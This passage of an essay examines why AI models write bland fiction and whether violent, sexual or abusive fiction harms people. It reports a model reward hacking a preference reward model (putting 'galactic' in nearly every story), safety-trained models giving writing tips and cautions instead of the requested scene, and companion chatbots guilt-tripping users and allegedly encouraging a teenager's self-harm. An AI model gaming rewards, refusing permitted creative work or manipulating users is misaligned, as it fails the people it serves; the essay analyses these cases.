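Yi and colleagues think models play villains badly because safety training teaches them to be honest and helpful, which makes it hard for them to speak as someone who is neither. Some of their results fit this explanation. Portrayals lost more points for negative traits (3.41 on average) than for neutral ones (3.23) or positive ones (3.16), and the villain traits that lost the most were hypocrisy, deceit and selfishness. Claude models, which the researchers regard as especially safety-focused, did worse than their general ability would suggest. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of a public ranking in which people vote for the better chatbot, but came 16th of 18 at playing villains.

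Training models to avoid certain traits doesn't easily explain other results in the same paper. Loyal paragons lost an average of 3.43 points, about as many as manipulative villains (3.39), and loyal villains lost 3.74, although developers don't train models to avoid loyalty.

One of the easiest villains for models to portray was Francis Begbie, the violent bully in Irvine Welsh's *Trainspotting*, with an average penalty of 1.29, though safety training ought to have made him one of the hardest. The hardest was John Beecham, the killer in Caleb Carr's *The Alienist*, at 3.88. Both men are violent, but Begbie is impulsive and irritable while Beecham is paranoid and withdrawn. Perhaps models do well with characters who say what they feel and badly with characters who hide it, whatever their morals, which would also explain why Maeve started shouting.

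Models from stricter companies did not drop much further than the rest, which suggests that strict rules were not the main cause. Grok 4, from a company with unusually loose rules on fiction, fell by 0.56 at the step to egoists, compared with 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When neither model reasoned step by step before answering, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 0.75 between paragons and villains, and the smaller Grok 4 Fast lost 0.72. However, every model in the test had been through some alignment training, so a shared habit of pleasantness could still be responsible.

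A rival explanation is that models are trained on less writing about villains. *The Storyteller in the Model* (2026) argues that a model asked to play a villain drifts towards the central roles in the stories it learned from. Villains make up only 2.6% of the scenes that Yi and colleagues started with, and published fiction may be similar. But rarity can't easily explain the drop at egoists, who are more common in the collection than paragons. It might if egoists are mostly minor characters whose thoughts the narrator seldom shows.

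The graders' scores could also be wrong, and the paper describes no check of them against human readers' judgments. A grader might mark down a charming villain for not sounding villainous, which would lower the scores even if the scenes were good.

### One model before and after training

A better experiment would compare a single model before and after alignment training by having both versions write scenes with the same villains. Human readers would judge the scenes without knowing which version wrote them. The researchers would have to word the prompts carefully, because a raw model continues a text instead of following an instruction, and its scenes could be rated lower only because they drifted from the task. It would also help to test a third version trained to follow instructions but without any examples about harm. If that version wrote good villains and the fully trained one didn't,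 safety training would be the likely cause.

Researchers have compared models before and after further training, but not to test how filtering affects writing quality. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) compared a raw version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with one trained to follow instructions. The training changed the style of fiction, including humour, mystery and romance, but had little effect on journalism and academic prose. Of all the models in the study, a raw version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human writing. This is good evidence that further training affects fiction more than other writing. However, the study didn't isolate the effect of safety training, which is only one part of that training, and measuring style can't show whether a villain is no longer malicious.

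*SoundnessBench* (2026) gives a reason for caution about blaming training when models are too agreeable. It tested whether models can recognise bad research ideas and found them far too generous. It also compared two versions of a Qwen model on 327 proposals, and the raw version caught 19.0% of the weak ones while the trained version caught 19.2%. A model can evidently be too lenient before it is trained to be agreeable, though judging a proposal is very different from writing a fictional murderer.

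### Stories that give away the ending

Most stories have no villain, so a writer may care more about whether models can hold a reader's attention. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024) found GPT-4's stories less suspenseful than human ones. The last two of the five turning points in GPT-4's stories came too early, and the gap in suspense widened towards the end.

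Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, tested newer models by measuring how hard the endings of their stories are to guess. Starting a tenth of the way through a story, one model reads the text so far after each sentence and writes 100 possible endings. A second model compares each with what actually happens. If 85 of the 100 are wrong, the story scores 0.85 at that point. The researchers compared these scores with marks from EQ-Bench, a popular writing test in which Claude Sonnet 4 grades stories on 22 criteria.

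| Stories | EQ-Bench mark | Unpredictability, whole story | Unpredictability, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 78.6 | 0.765 | 0.607 |
| Amateur stories, selected | 60.9 | 0.693 | 0.311 |
| Amateur stories, unselected | 45.8 | 0.656 | 0.375 |
| Ten leading models | 81.9 | 0.630 | 0.215 |

Nearly four in five guesses were right in the last fifth of a model's story. Even unselected amateurs wrote endings that were harder to guess. The EQ-Bench judge still rated the models' stories above those in *The New Yorker*, which is another reason to be wary of tests in which one model grades another.

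Sui and colleagues admit that an unpredictable story isn't always tense, since nonsense is unpredictable too. To check the measure, they had five readers rate six model-written stories for tension. The ratings agreed with the measure on 11 of the 15 possible pairs of stories. That is encouraging, but six stories is a very small sample.

One of the *New Yorker* stories is John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", in which a married man walks a woman home and goes up to see her flat. The tension comes from not knowing whether they will touch. A toxicity filter would remove almost nothing from this scene, so if a model can't write one like it, filtering is unlikely to be the reason.

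Sui and colleagues also raised the tension without retraining the models. They had a model break a published story into seven steps and note what made each one work. The model then planned a new story, deciding at each step what the reader would learn and what would stay hidden, before writing it. Unpredictability in the last fifth rose from 0.137 to 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.185 to 0.296 for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 0.329 to 0.443 for GPT-5.2. All three were still well short of *The New Yorker*, but much of the flatness seems to be a default that a writer can override. The novelist could tell the model what the husband is hiding and that he must not admit it before the chapter ends.

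### Stories with a moral

Russell and colleagues compared the models' stories with the human originals on 304 features of plot, character and structure. The five models dated from late 2025 and early 2026, and included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The narrator commented on the theme in 77% of the models' stories, compared with 52% of the human ones. The models' plots were tidier and usually followed a single thread, and their heroes' choices were less morally ambiguous. A language model identified the features, but the researchers checked a sample against human readers, who mostly agreed with it.

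So the morals that writing students complained about in 2023 are still there. But half of published human-written short stories also have a narrator who explains the theme, so a moral alone is not a sign of filtering. Morals become a problem when a writer gets one in nearly every story, whether or not she wants it.

Tidy stories can also hide a subject. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) examined stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for different countries. In those about Israel, war stayed in the background, and neighbours could settle their differences through community organising. In those about Palestinians, the war was more visible, but the characters were hopeful and passive, and nothing was resolved. The study suggests that the model may have averaged out its training data, that developers may have filtered words such as "terrorist" from that data, or that alignment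 training may have discouraged anything resembling incitement. It could not test which explanation was right.

### What readers' votes teach a model

There is better evidence about one possible cause, which is training on people's preferences. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a Qwen model to write short stories that would please a reward model. A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of texts and then scores new ones. The difference between two scores gives the chance that a reader would prefer the first text:

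chance of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If story A scores one point more than story B, the program expects readers to choose A about 73% of the time.

The Qwen model wrote 16 stories for each prompt, and the training made it more likely to write like those that scored above the group's average. Over 200 rounds, the reward model's scores kept rising, but the model's EQ-Bench score peaked at 58.9 and then fell to 54.8. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt was about. The training also encouraged antagonists who instantly change sides and endings that tidily prove someone right.

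The reward contained no safety rules, so this is fairly strong evidence that a model can learn to let villains off lightly even without a filter. It is weaker evidence that readers' taste is to blame. Nobody who voted on those stories was asking for the word "galactic" in all of them, so the model had learned to exploit the program's mistakes as well as what it got right about readers' taste. The Qwen model had also been through alignment training before the experiment, and may already have tended to write reconciliations.

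Baldo and colleagues then tried a remedy. Every five rounds, another language model read a sample of the stories and described any bad habit that the reward seemed to encourage. From then on, stories lost half a point for each of these habits. EQ-Bench scores peaked higher, at 62.1, and finished at 60.5. A company could use the same method to discourage its model from writing villains who suddenly repent, without relaxing any safety rules.

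### How a model learns to soften

Some safety training does teach softening directly. Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *SHARD*, wanted models to stop refusing sensitive questions that they could answer safely. Their method has four steps:

1. The model rewrites a sensitive request as a safer one, following a set of written rules.
2. It revises its original answer to suit the safer request.
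3. A second model compares the two answers, and the researchers keep the revised one only if it is more helpful.
4. The researchers train the model on the original request paired with the revised answer.

After this training, the model goes straight to the revised kind of answer. The user never sees the safer request, so she doesn't know that the model has answered a slightly different question. This is often an improvement for someone who would otherwise get a refusal, but it can leave a novelist with softer writing than she asked for.

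The rules make this likely. When a request about sex has a literary purpose, one rule requires the model to keep the purpose but turn graphic detail into "neutral, non-arousing, clinical, or high-level language". Another requires it to avoid an erotic tone. A love scene written this way would read like a medical textbook. Under a fairness rule, the model replaces jokes and narratives that normalise discrimination with "neutral, respectful language", which would ruin the 1930s politician's speech.

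These rules are stricter than the philosophy they are based on. Manoranjan and colleagues began with eleven principles, drawn largely from John Stuart Mill's argument that only harm to others can justify restricting someone. GPT-5.4 then turned them into detailed rules for each kind of content. It is hard to see whom a graphic scene between two invented adults would harm, so Mill would probably have allowed it.

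In one of the paper's examples, a user asked for the best way to get away with murder in the plot of a mystery novel. Before the training, a small Llama model suggested devices such as red herrings, an unreliable narrator and several suspects with complex motives. Afterwards, its suggestions were vaguer, and its answer treated the details of a murder as less important than "emotional resonance and social commentary" and mentioned telling stories "responsibly". The judge preferred the first answer. But the training could also help writers. When another user asked how to "blow up" their creative writing process, a Qwen model without the training declined to help destroy it, while the trained version gave sensible advice on starting afresh.

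Rewriting improved answers to the most harmful requests the most. In a test of the rewriting steps without the final training, the judge preferred the revised answer to these requests 63.4% of the time and the original 21.4% of the time. For harmless requests, it preferred each about equally often (31.9% and 32.0%). Most questions about a novel are harmless, so a novelist would gain little from the method and could lose some useful detail.

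Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, also tried to reduce needless refusals. They built a training set of only 2,400 examples. Half teach a model to handle harmful requests, and the other half contain requests that sound harmful but aren't. They had a language model write the sample answers for the second half, with instructions to help with the safe part of a request, add a caution about anything ambiguous, and finish with a short summary and an offer of more help.

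The result was a success by the usual measure. A Llama model trained on the set refused about 28% of harmless requests across five tests, compared with about half after training on either of two much larger safety datasets.

The paper prints some of the trained model's answers in full. One user asked for the next part of a novel about John, a stealthy fighter in an illegal underground tournament, with a detailed account of his tactics. The model gave three tips on writing fight scenes instead of the scene itself, warned that the subject needs sensitivity, and recommended a clear "moral" or "redemption" arc so that readers understand the consequences. Another user asked how to obliterate a city in a strategy board game. The model suggested three strategies, then cautioned that this might distress players with a personal connection to the city.

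The evaluators counted both answers as successes, the first because it was safe and the second because it wasn't a refusal. A novelist who asked for a chapter and got advice would call the first answer a failure. A company that judged its models by these tests could make them steadily worse at fiction while their test scores improved.

This paper also comes closest to isolating a cause, though only for a small habit of style. About 65% of the sample answers to harmless requests end with a sentence such as "I hope this helps". Li and colleagues trained the same starting model on the full set and on the safety half alone, then gave both versions prompts designed to get round safety rules. The version trained on the full set ended 20% of its safe answers with such a sentence, and the other version never did. So 1,200 polite examples changed how the model answered quite different requests. Cautions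 and redemption arcs could spread in the same way, but the researchers didn't count those.

Both experiments used open models, most of them fairly small, and neither paper shows that a commercial chatbot learned to write like this. Li and colleagues also chose their printed examples by hand to illustrate the pattern, so the examples can't show how common it is.

### Safe models that still write well

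There is some evidence that safety training needn't spoil fiction. GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 for villains, higher than the average model's score for egoists. Yi and colleagues suggest that its training may take more account of context, but this is a guess because they didn't examine the training. Leading models' high EQ-Bench scores are further evidence that safety training is compatible with good fiction, if a language model can be trusted to judge stories by other language models.

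Li and colleagues checked for side effects by giving another Llama model four standard tests before and after their training. Its general knowledge score fell from 68.4% to 66.9%, its mathematics scores fell by about two points, and its science score rose slightly. This suggests that a small amount of safety training does little general damage. However, none of the four tests involved writing a story, and later training seems to change a model's style most in fiction.

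The 2026 studies also don't settle how current models handle dark material, because neither reported separately on violent or cruel stories. Russell and colleagues drew on general anthologies, and Sui and colleagues used prompts from many genres. The models in Moral RolePlay have all since been replaced.

A novelist can roughly test whether a model can write menace by asking for the kitchen scene twice, the second time with an instruction that the husband must never raise his voice or say what he wants. If the second version is much more frightening, the model could write menace but needed more specific instructions. If the husband apologises in both versions, she should probably try another model.

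## Whether violent, sexual or abusive fiction harms anyone

Filters block some stories and may make others blander, so the case for them depends on how much harm they prevent. Violent, sexual or abusive fiction could harm the adults who read or write it, children who come across it, or the real people and groups it depicts. It could also harm strangers if it changes how readers behave. Psychologists have studied violent television and video games for decades, but they have done far less work on written fiction and have only begun to study stories that a chatbot writes on request.

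### Violent stories and aggression

The best evidence on whether violent entertainment makes people more aggressive comes from studies that follow the same young people over time. Most of the recent ones are about video games, which are closer to interactive fiction than novels are because the player decides whom to attack. Dartmouth's *Children's Violent Video Game Play Associated with Increased Physical Aggressive Behavior* (2018) describes a meta-analysis of 24 studies with more than 17,000 participants, which found that those who played violent games tended to become more physically aggressive. *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships* (Drummond, Sauer and Ferguson, 2020) pooled 28 samples with about 21,000 young people and found a weaker link.

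Both meta-analyses measured the link as a correlation, r, which is 0 when two things are unrelated and 1 when they go together perfectly. To see what a small correlation means, split the young people into a heavier-playing half and a lighter-playing half. If playing and aggression both follow bell curves, the share of the heavier players who are also in the more aggressive half is roughly

share = ½ + arcsin(r) ÷ π.

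| Estimate | r | Heavier players in the more aggressive half |
|---|---|---|
| No link at all | 0 | 50% |
| Dartmouth meta-analysis | 0.078 | 52.5% |
| Drummond and colleagues, all samples | 0.059 | 51.9% |
| Drummond and colleagues, studies with more good practices | 0.012 | 50.4% |

Even the largest estimate adds only two or three heavy players in every hundred to the more aggressive half.

Researchers disagree mainly about how to interpret correlations this small. Drummond and colleagues decided in advance to treat anything below 0.10 as too small to support a meaningful link, because flaws in a study's design can easily produce a tiny correlation. They acknowledge that this threshold is controversial, since one reviewer of their paper wanted 0.04 and another 0.2. They also found larger correlations in studies that cited no conflicting research (0.114) than in the others (0.032). The correlation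 did not grow over longer periods, although it should if the effects of playing build up. Their near-zero figure for the better studies comes from an exploratory analysis, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Maya Mathur and Tyler VanderWeele compared the rival meta-analyses of violent video games and concluded that they mostly agree that the games have a consistent but small harmful effect. The Association for Psychological Science's *More Common Ground Than Conflict in Video Game Data* adds that researchers have not agreed on how large an effect must be to matter in the real world.

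Aggression in these studies also includes acts much milder than crime, which can be as minor as shoving a classmate or shouting at a brother. In 2015 the American Psychological Association linked violent games to aggression but not to violent crime. *Reexamining the Findings of the American Psychological Association's 2015 Task Force* recounts criticism of even the link to aggression. Most participants in the studies were young, so the research is weaker evidence about adults, who are most likely to ask a chatbot for a murder scene in a novel.

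A few experiments have tested how written stories affect university students. In *Backbiting and bloodshed in books*, Coyne, Ridge and colleagues (2012) gave students a story containing either physical aggression or "relational" aggression, which means harming someone's friendships or reputation. According to Pacific Standard's *Reading Fiction Impacts Aggressive Behavior*, 67 students in the first experiment read about a quarrel between a college freshman and her roommate, and those whose version ended in a physical fight were more physically aggressive in a task soon afterwards. In the second experiment, students who read about relational aggression were more relationally aggressive. Neither experiment had a group that read a peaceful story, so the results suggest that readers copy the kind of aggression they read about, but not that reading made them more aggressive overall. The results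 also can't show whether the effect lasted until the next day.

*When God Sanctions Killing* may be more useful for judging fiction, because all the participants read about the same violence. The passage supposedly came from the Bible or an ancient scroll, and half the participants also read that God approved of the killing. They then played a game in which the winner could blast the loser with loud noise. Participants were more aggressive if the passage mentioned God's approval, especially if they were believers. The two versions would get nearly the same toxicity score. The experiment is about scripture, which believers take as true, but it gives some support to judging a scene by whether the work approves of the cruelty in it.

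### Written erotica

Most research on sexual material concerns pictures and video, and psychologists still dispute whether pornography makes men more likely to commit sexual violence. Studies of written erotica are fewer and mostly small. The best known is a 2014 survey by Amy Bonomi and colleagues of 655 American women aged 18 to 24. Women who had read *Fifty Shades of Grey*, a bestselling novel about a controlling and sexually dominant billionaire, were more likely than others to have had a partner who shouted or swore at them. But the researchers asked about the book and past partners at the same time, so they could not tell whether reading it had any effect. Women who had been in such a relationship may have been more interested in the book, or something else may have led to both.

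In 2000, Amanda Diekman and colleagues found that female students who read a lot of romance novels had more negative attitudes to condoms, which the characters in those novels seldom used. In an experiment, students' attitudes improved after they read love stories in which the couple used a condom. Erotic fiction can evidently affect what readers think is normal. A writer or a model could add condom use to a sex scene, but a filter that removed the scene would remove the condom use too.

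There is no good evidence that reading consensual erotica harms adults, and there is slight evidence that it can help some of them. In one small trial, women with low sexual desire improved about as much after reading erotic fiction as after reading a self-help book. Stories that present rape as something the victim enjoys are a more serious concern. In laboratory studies from the 1980s, men who listened to such stories became more likely to believe that women enjoy being raped. These studies measured beliefs shortly afterwards, not behaviour, but they are a reason to treat approving accounts of rape differently from other erotica.

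### Stories that answer back

A chatbot, unlike a printed novel, can play a lover who remembers the user's bad day at work and is available every night, so the story may become more like a relationship. Several recent experiments have tested whether this harms people, though the participants chatted and weren't asked to write fiction.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on their relationships or loneliness. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater effect, positive or negative, on their interactions with friends and family. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that four weeks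 after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

A larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who discussed personal topics became slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but tended to depend less on the chatbot. Among heavy users, impersonal conversation was associated with greater dependence. Every group in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was worse than not using one.

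Conversations with user-created characters on Character.AI are closer to fiction. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who use the service, and 237 of them donated their chat histories. Romantic role-play appeared in 68.0% of the donated conversations, and role-play about illicit or taboo subjects in 30.7%.

Only 11.8% of the users said companionship was their main reason for using the service. These users reported lower well-being than the rest, and the gap was about as large as the one between single people and everyone else. But people who used the chatbots more intensively reported higher well-being overall. A survey can't show whether the low well-being or the chatbot use came first, because unhappy people may be more likely to look for a companion.

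The study also doesn't reliably separate companionship from fiction. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a romantic scene may be part of a story rather than part of a relationship with the chatbot, but their analysis of the chats could count both as companionship. Someone writing a love affair between two vampires could then be grouped with someone who treats the chatbot as a girlfriend.

Smaller studies of people who do regard a chatbot as a partner have mixed results. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) examined 1,506 posts from a Reddit community for such people. It found no mention of harm in 71.0% of them, while 9.5% described emotional dependence or addiction and 4.6% described confusion about what was real. These figures may understate harm, because a forum for enthusiasts probably attracts few people who were unhappy with their chatbot and stopped using it. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026),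 based on 30 interviews, argues that a chatbot intensifies whatever emotional state the user brings to it. Most of the young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) thought that their companions had done them good, but one of them had stopped taking medication and left therapy after his companion helped him manage stress.

Some of the risk comes from how the products behave, whatever the subject of the conversation. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), 16 young adults kept diaries that included their AI companions' messages, and the researchers concluded that the chatbots' features work together to "manufacture intimacy". An audit cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that five of six major companion apps tried to manipulate users who were saying goodbye, for example by making them feel guilty. A company could stop this without filtering any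 fiction. For role-play, *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) similarly suggests keeping fictional characters clearly separate from the chatbot's usual persona so that users are less likely to become attached to them.

None of these studies isolates the effect of fiction. *Frictionless Love* (2026) observes that researchers rarely even distinguish between the roles an AI companion plays, such as partner, guide or caretaker. A better experiment would randomly assign some people to write a romance about two invented characters with a chatbot, and others to play the chatbot's lover, using the same model and equally explicit language. If only the second group became dependent, companies would have a reason to restrict romantic role-play but not love scenes. This seems the more likely result, but nobody has shown it yet.

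### Children and teenagers

Evidence about children is more worrying than evidence about adults, but little of it concerns written fiction. *Prospective Associations Between Preschool Exposure to Violent Televiewing and Externalizing Behavior* found that boys who had watched violent television at preschool age, according to their parents, described themselves as more aggressive 11 years later than other boys did. A study like this can't fully separate the effects of violent television from those of the kind of home where a small child watches it.

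Fiction about suicide may be riskier than fiction about fights. Netflix released *13 Reasons Why*, a drama about a teenage girl's suicide, at the end of March 2017. Jeffrey Bridge and colleagues calculated that suicides among Americans aged 10 to 17 were 28.9% higher in April than expected. Dan Romer reanalysed the figures, allowing for an existing rise in teenage suicide, and found much weaker evidence of an effect. The possible harm is so serious that leaving suicide methods out of teenagers' stories makes sense even while researchers disagree, but forbidding the subject altogether would need better evidence.

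Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots, apparently written by teenagers. Some posters used fictional scenes to approach painful experiences because the distance made those experiences easier to think about. One had tried out different pronouns in a chat before using them with people. Others described harm. Characters turned romantic or sexual when the user had asked for something else, and some carried on after the user told them to stop. One person sometimes couldn't remember whether an event had happened in life or in a chat, and another felt uncomfortably like the characters they played.

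The researchers used a language model to guess the ages of the people who posted, and they searched for words associated with attachment, distress and overuse, so the posts can't show how common these problems are. But they do show that ignoring a user's refusal is itself a problem. A chatbot can avoid it by following the user's instructions about the scene, which is also what novelists want.

The most serious allegations came from lawsuits against Character.AI. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits* reports that she alleged he had formed an emotionally and sexually manipulative relationship with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. Shortly before his death,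 the chatbot told him it loved him and urged him to return to it. According to LegalReader's *Google and Character.AI Settle Wrongful Death Lawsuit with Florida Mother* (2026), Garcia said the chatbot had presented itself as a friend, a romantic partner and a psychotherapist. In another case, a chatbot allegedly encouraged a 17-year-old to harm himself and suggested that violence against his parents could be justified because they had limited his screen time.

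In October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). It settled Garcia's case in January 2026, along with four others in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC 17 News. The terms weren't immediately available, and neither Character.AI nor Google admitted liability. A federal judge had earlier rejected a free-speech argument for dismissing Garcia's case, but the settlement means no jury will decide whether the chatbot contributed to her son's death.

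Kentucky also sued the company in 2026. Its Attorney General objected that teenagers could still use a feature called Stories, in which they set up scenarios for chatbots to act out with one another, and that some of these scenarios were romantic or explicit.

On October 12, 2026, Character.AI filed for bankruptcy, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it would keep running while it looked for a buyer and close the platform if no suitable bid came. According to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) set an auction for December 1 and court hearings on the sale for December 3 and 4. Bankruptcy normally pauses private lawsuits,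 but states can usually continue to enforce their laws.

In August 2025 Reuters revealed an internal Meta document that allowed the company's chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. In *Meta Thought It Was Okay For Its AI Chatbot To Tell Kids*, Zafar describes an exchange that the guidelines treated as acceptable, in which the chatbot spoke to the child as a lover. Meta confirmed the document was genuine and told Reuters it had removed those passages, according to PC Gamer's *Meta's AI rules permitted 'sensual' chats with kids*.

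These cases often come up in arguments about fiction, but only Kentucky's complaint about Stories is about storytelling.

| Case | Was there a story? | Did a character treat the young person as a partner? |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia's lawsuit | Only a character borrowed from one | Yes, according to Garcia |
| The 17-year-old's lawsuit | None reported | None reported; the chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and violence |
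| Kentucky's complaint about Stories | Yes, acted out between chatbots | No |
| Meta's guidelines | No | Yes |

The cases are good evidence for keeping chatbots from courting children or encouraging them to hurt themselves, but they give little reason to refuse to help a sixteen-year-old write about a couple who break up.

In Reuters' *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (2025), Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, also distinguished between a platform that lets a user post something troubling and one that produces it. This difference helps explain why chatbot companies have stricter rules than a fan-fiction archive, whose volunteers didn't write the stories.

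### Real people in invented scenes

Sexual stories about celebrities have been common for decades. Several readers interviewed in *I Owe Everything I Know About Sex To Fan Fiction* (Wehniainen, 2026) grew up on stories about members of One Direction or Panic! at the Disco. Most such stories are posted on sites where readers know the stories are invented. A famous singer may find them unpleasant, but they are unlikely to change what anyone believes about him.

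A private person has much less protection. In 1995 Jake Baker, a University of Michigan student, posted a story online about the rape and murder of a woman he had named after a classmate. Federal prosecutors charged him with making threats, eventually relying on emails he had exchanged with another man. The courts dismissed the case because the emails weren't meant to intimidate anyone. In 2009 British prosecutors dropped an obscenity case against Darryn Walker over a story about the murder of the pop group Girls Aloud.

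Newer laws focus on images. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, but it doesn't cover text. Someone depicted in a written story may be able to sue for defamation if readers would take it as fact. Readers are most likely to do so when the text doesn't look like a story. Obviously invented erotica about a schoolgirl is cruel, but her schoolmates are more likely to believe a fake diary or fake messages written in her name.

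No good study measures how often violent, sexual or abusive stories about real people hurt anyone, so the case for restricting them rests on a few known incidents and common sense. The case is still strong for protecting private individuals, because a novelist can easily change their names. It is weaker for public figures, because satire needs to ridicule real politicians, and a rule against every humiliating scene would prevent that.

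Hateful fiction can do harm when people pass it off as fact. In 1868 the German writer Hermann Goedsche published *Biarritz*, a novel with a chapter in which Jewish leaders meet in a Prague cemetery and plot to rule the world. Antisemites later reprinted part of it as the genuine speech of a rabbi. The chapter helped inspire *The Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a forgery that the Nazis used as propaganda. *The Turner Diaries*, a 1978 American novel about a white-supremacist revolution, did harm even though it was presented as fiction. Timothy McVeigh sold copies of it at gun shows, and had pages from it in his car on the day he bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, killing 168 people.

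Both novelists shared the hatred they wrote about, which makes their books quite unlike a novel that shows a demagogue ruining a town. But a reader can copy out the demagogue's speech without the scenes that show the harm he does. A novelist can reduce this risk by having him refer repeatedly to invented details, such as a local shopkeeper, a debt and last week's council meeting. The speech will then be better fiction and less useful as a leaflet.

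### Sexual text about minors

Chatbot companies forbid sexual stories about minors even when every character is invented. One reason is that a company can't tell whether the child in a story is invented, or whether the user plans to show the text to a child to make abuse seem normal. A model that has learned to write such material may also produce it for people who never asked, as happened to players of AI Dungeon. Suppliers and investors don't want to be associated with it, and the text itself can be illegal in some countries.

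In the United States, federal child-pornography law covers images, not text. To prosecute someone for writing a story, the government has to show that the story is obscene under the Miller test. The Supreme Court held in 1973 that words alone can be obscene, and prosecutors occasionally bring such cases. In 2008 Karen Fletcher, a Pennsylvania woman, pleaded guilty to obscenity charges for publishing stories about child abuse on a subscription website, and received probation. She said she had written them to cope with being abused as a child.

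The law in England and Wales is similar in this respect. The offences of possessing indecent photographs or drawings of children don't cover stories, but prosecutors can use the Obscene Publications Act against someone who publishes one. Since 2015 it has also been a crime to possess a written guide to sexually abusing children.

Canada's Criminal Code goes further and treats writing as child sexual abuse material if its main characteristic is the description, for a sexual purpose, of unlawful sexual activity with someone under 18. It also bans writing that advocates such activity. The law allows a defence for work that has a legitimate artistic purpose and poses no undue risk to minors, but a writer may have to go to court to use it. The Quebec novelist Yvan Godbout faced charges over a scene in a horror novel in which a father abuses his daughter. A judge acquitted him in 2020 and found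 parts of the law unconstitutional. A company that offers one chatbot in all three countries has a reason to follow the strictest country's law.

Very little is known about how sexual stories about children affect readers. The ban on sexual photographs of children doesn't depend on their effect on viewers, because making them, unlike writing a story, requires the abuse of a real child. People who want to ban the stories fear that they strengthen a reader's sexual interest in children or weaken his inhibitions, while some opponents of a ban suggest that the stories could serve as a substitute for abuse. Researchers can't ethically run the experiment that would decide between these views. When Canada's Supreme Court upheld most of the country's child pornography law in 2001, it accepted that Parliament had a "reasoned apprehension of harm" without requiring scientific proof.

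A company can defend its ban in the same way, because the possible harm is grave and few novels need a sexualised description of a child. This defence doesn't cover every mention of abuse. A survivor's account has real value, as does a novel that makes clear what an adult did to a child without inviting the reader to enjoy it, and no evidence of harm could justify refusing to help with either.

### What people gain from dark material

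Writing about terrible experiences can do people some good. James Pennebaker and Sandra Beall tested this in 1986 by asking students to write about their worst experiences for 15 minutes a day, four days in a row, and many researchers have repeated the exercise. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 randomised studies found an average benefit to health and well-being of r = 0.075. That is about as small as the link between violent games and aggression, so anyone who dismisses one as too small should dismiss the other too. The evidence for the benefit is stronger, though, because the researchers randomly assigned what people wrote about.

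One of these experiments tested fiction. In 1996 Melanie Greenberg and colleagues asked female students who had been through a trauma to write about either that trauma, an imaginary one, or trivial events. Over the following month, both trauma groups made fewer visits to the doctor for illness than the group that wrote about trivial events. The students who had invented a trauma were also less depressed straight after writing than those who had described their own. The students wrote by themselves, so the experiment can't show whether a story written mostly by a chatbot would help as much. But it suggests that a chatbot that refuses to discuss an invented assault could be withholding something useful.

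Sexual fiction can teach young people things that school leaves out. One of the women Wehniainen interviewed, who was sexually abused as a child, said a story she found in her mid-teens was the best education about consent she ever received. She is now a doctoral candidate in clinical psychology and writes erotic fiction. Another, whose Catholic schools taught no sex education, began looking up contraception because of the stories she read. She thought comparing boys with the ones in the stories had made her choosier and protected her a few times. The stories also gave her some unrealistic ideas about sex, and at first she wondered whether she was doing something wrong. All five readers Wehniainen interviewed were adults looking back fondly, and people the stories had upset or misled would have had little reason to volunteer.
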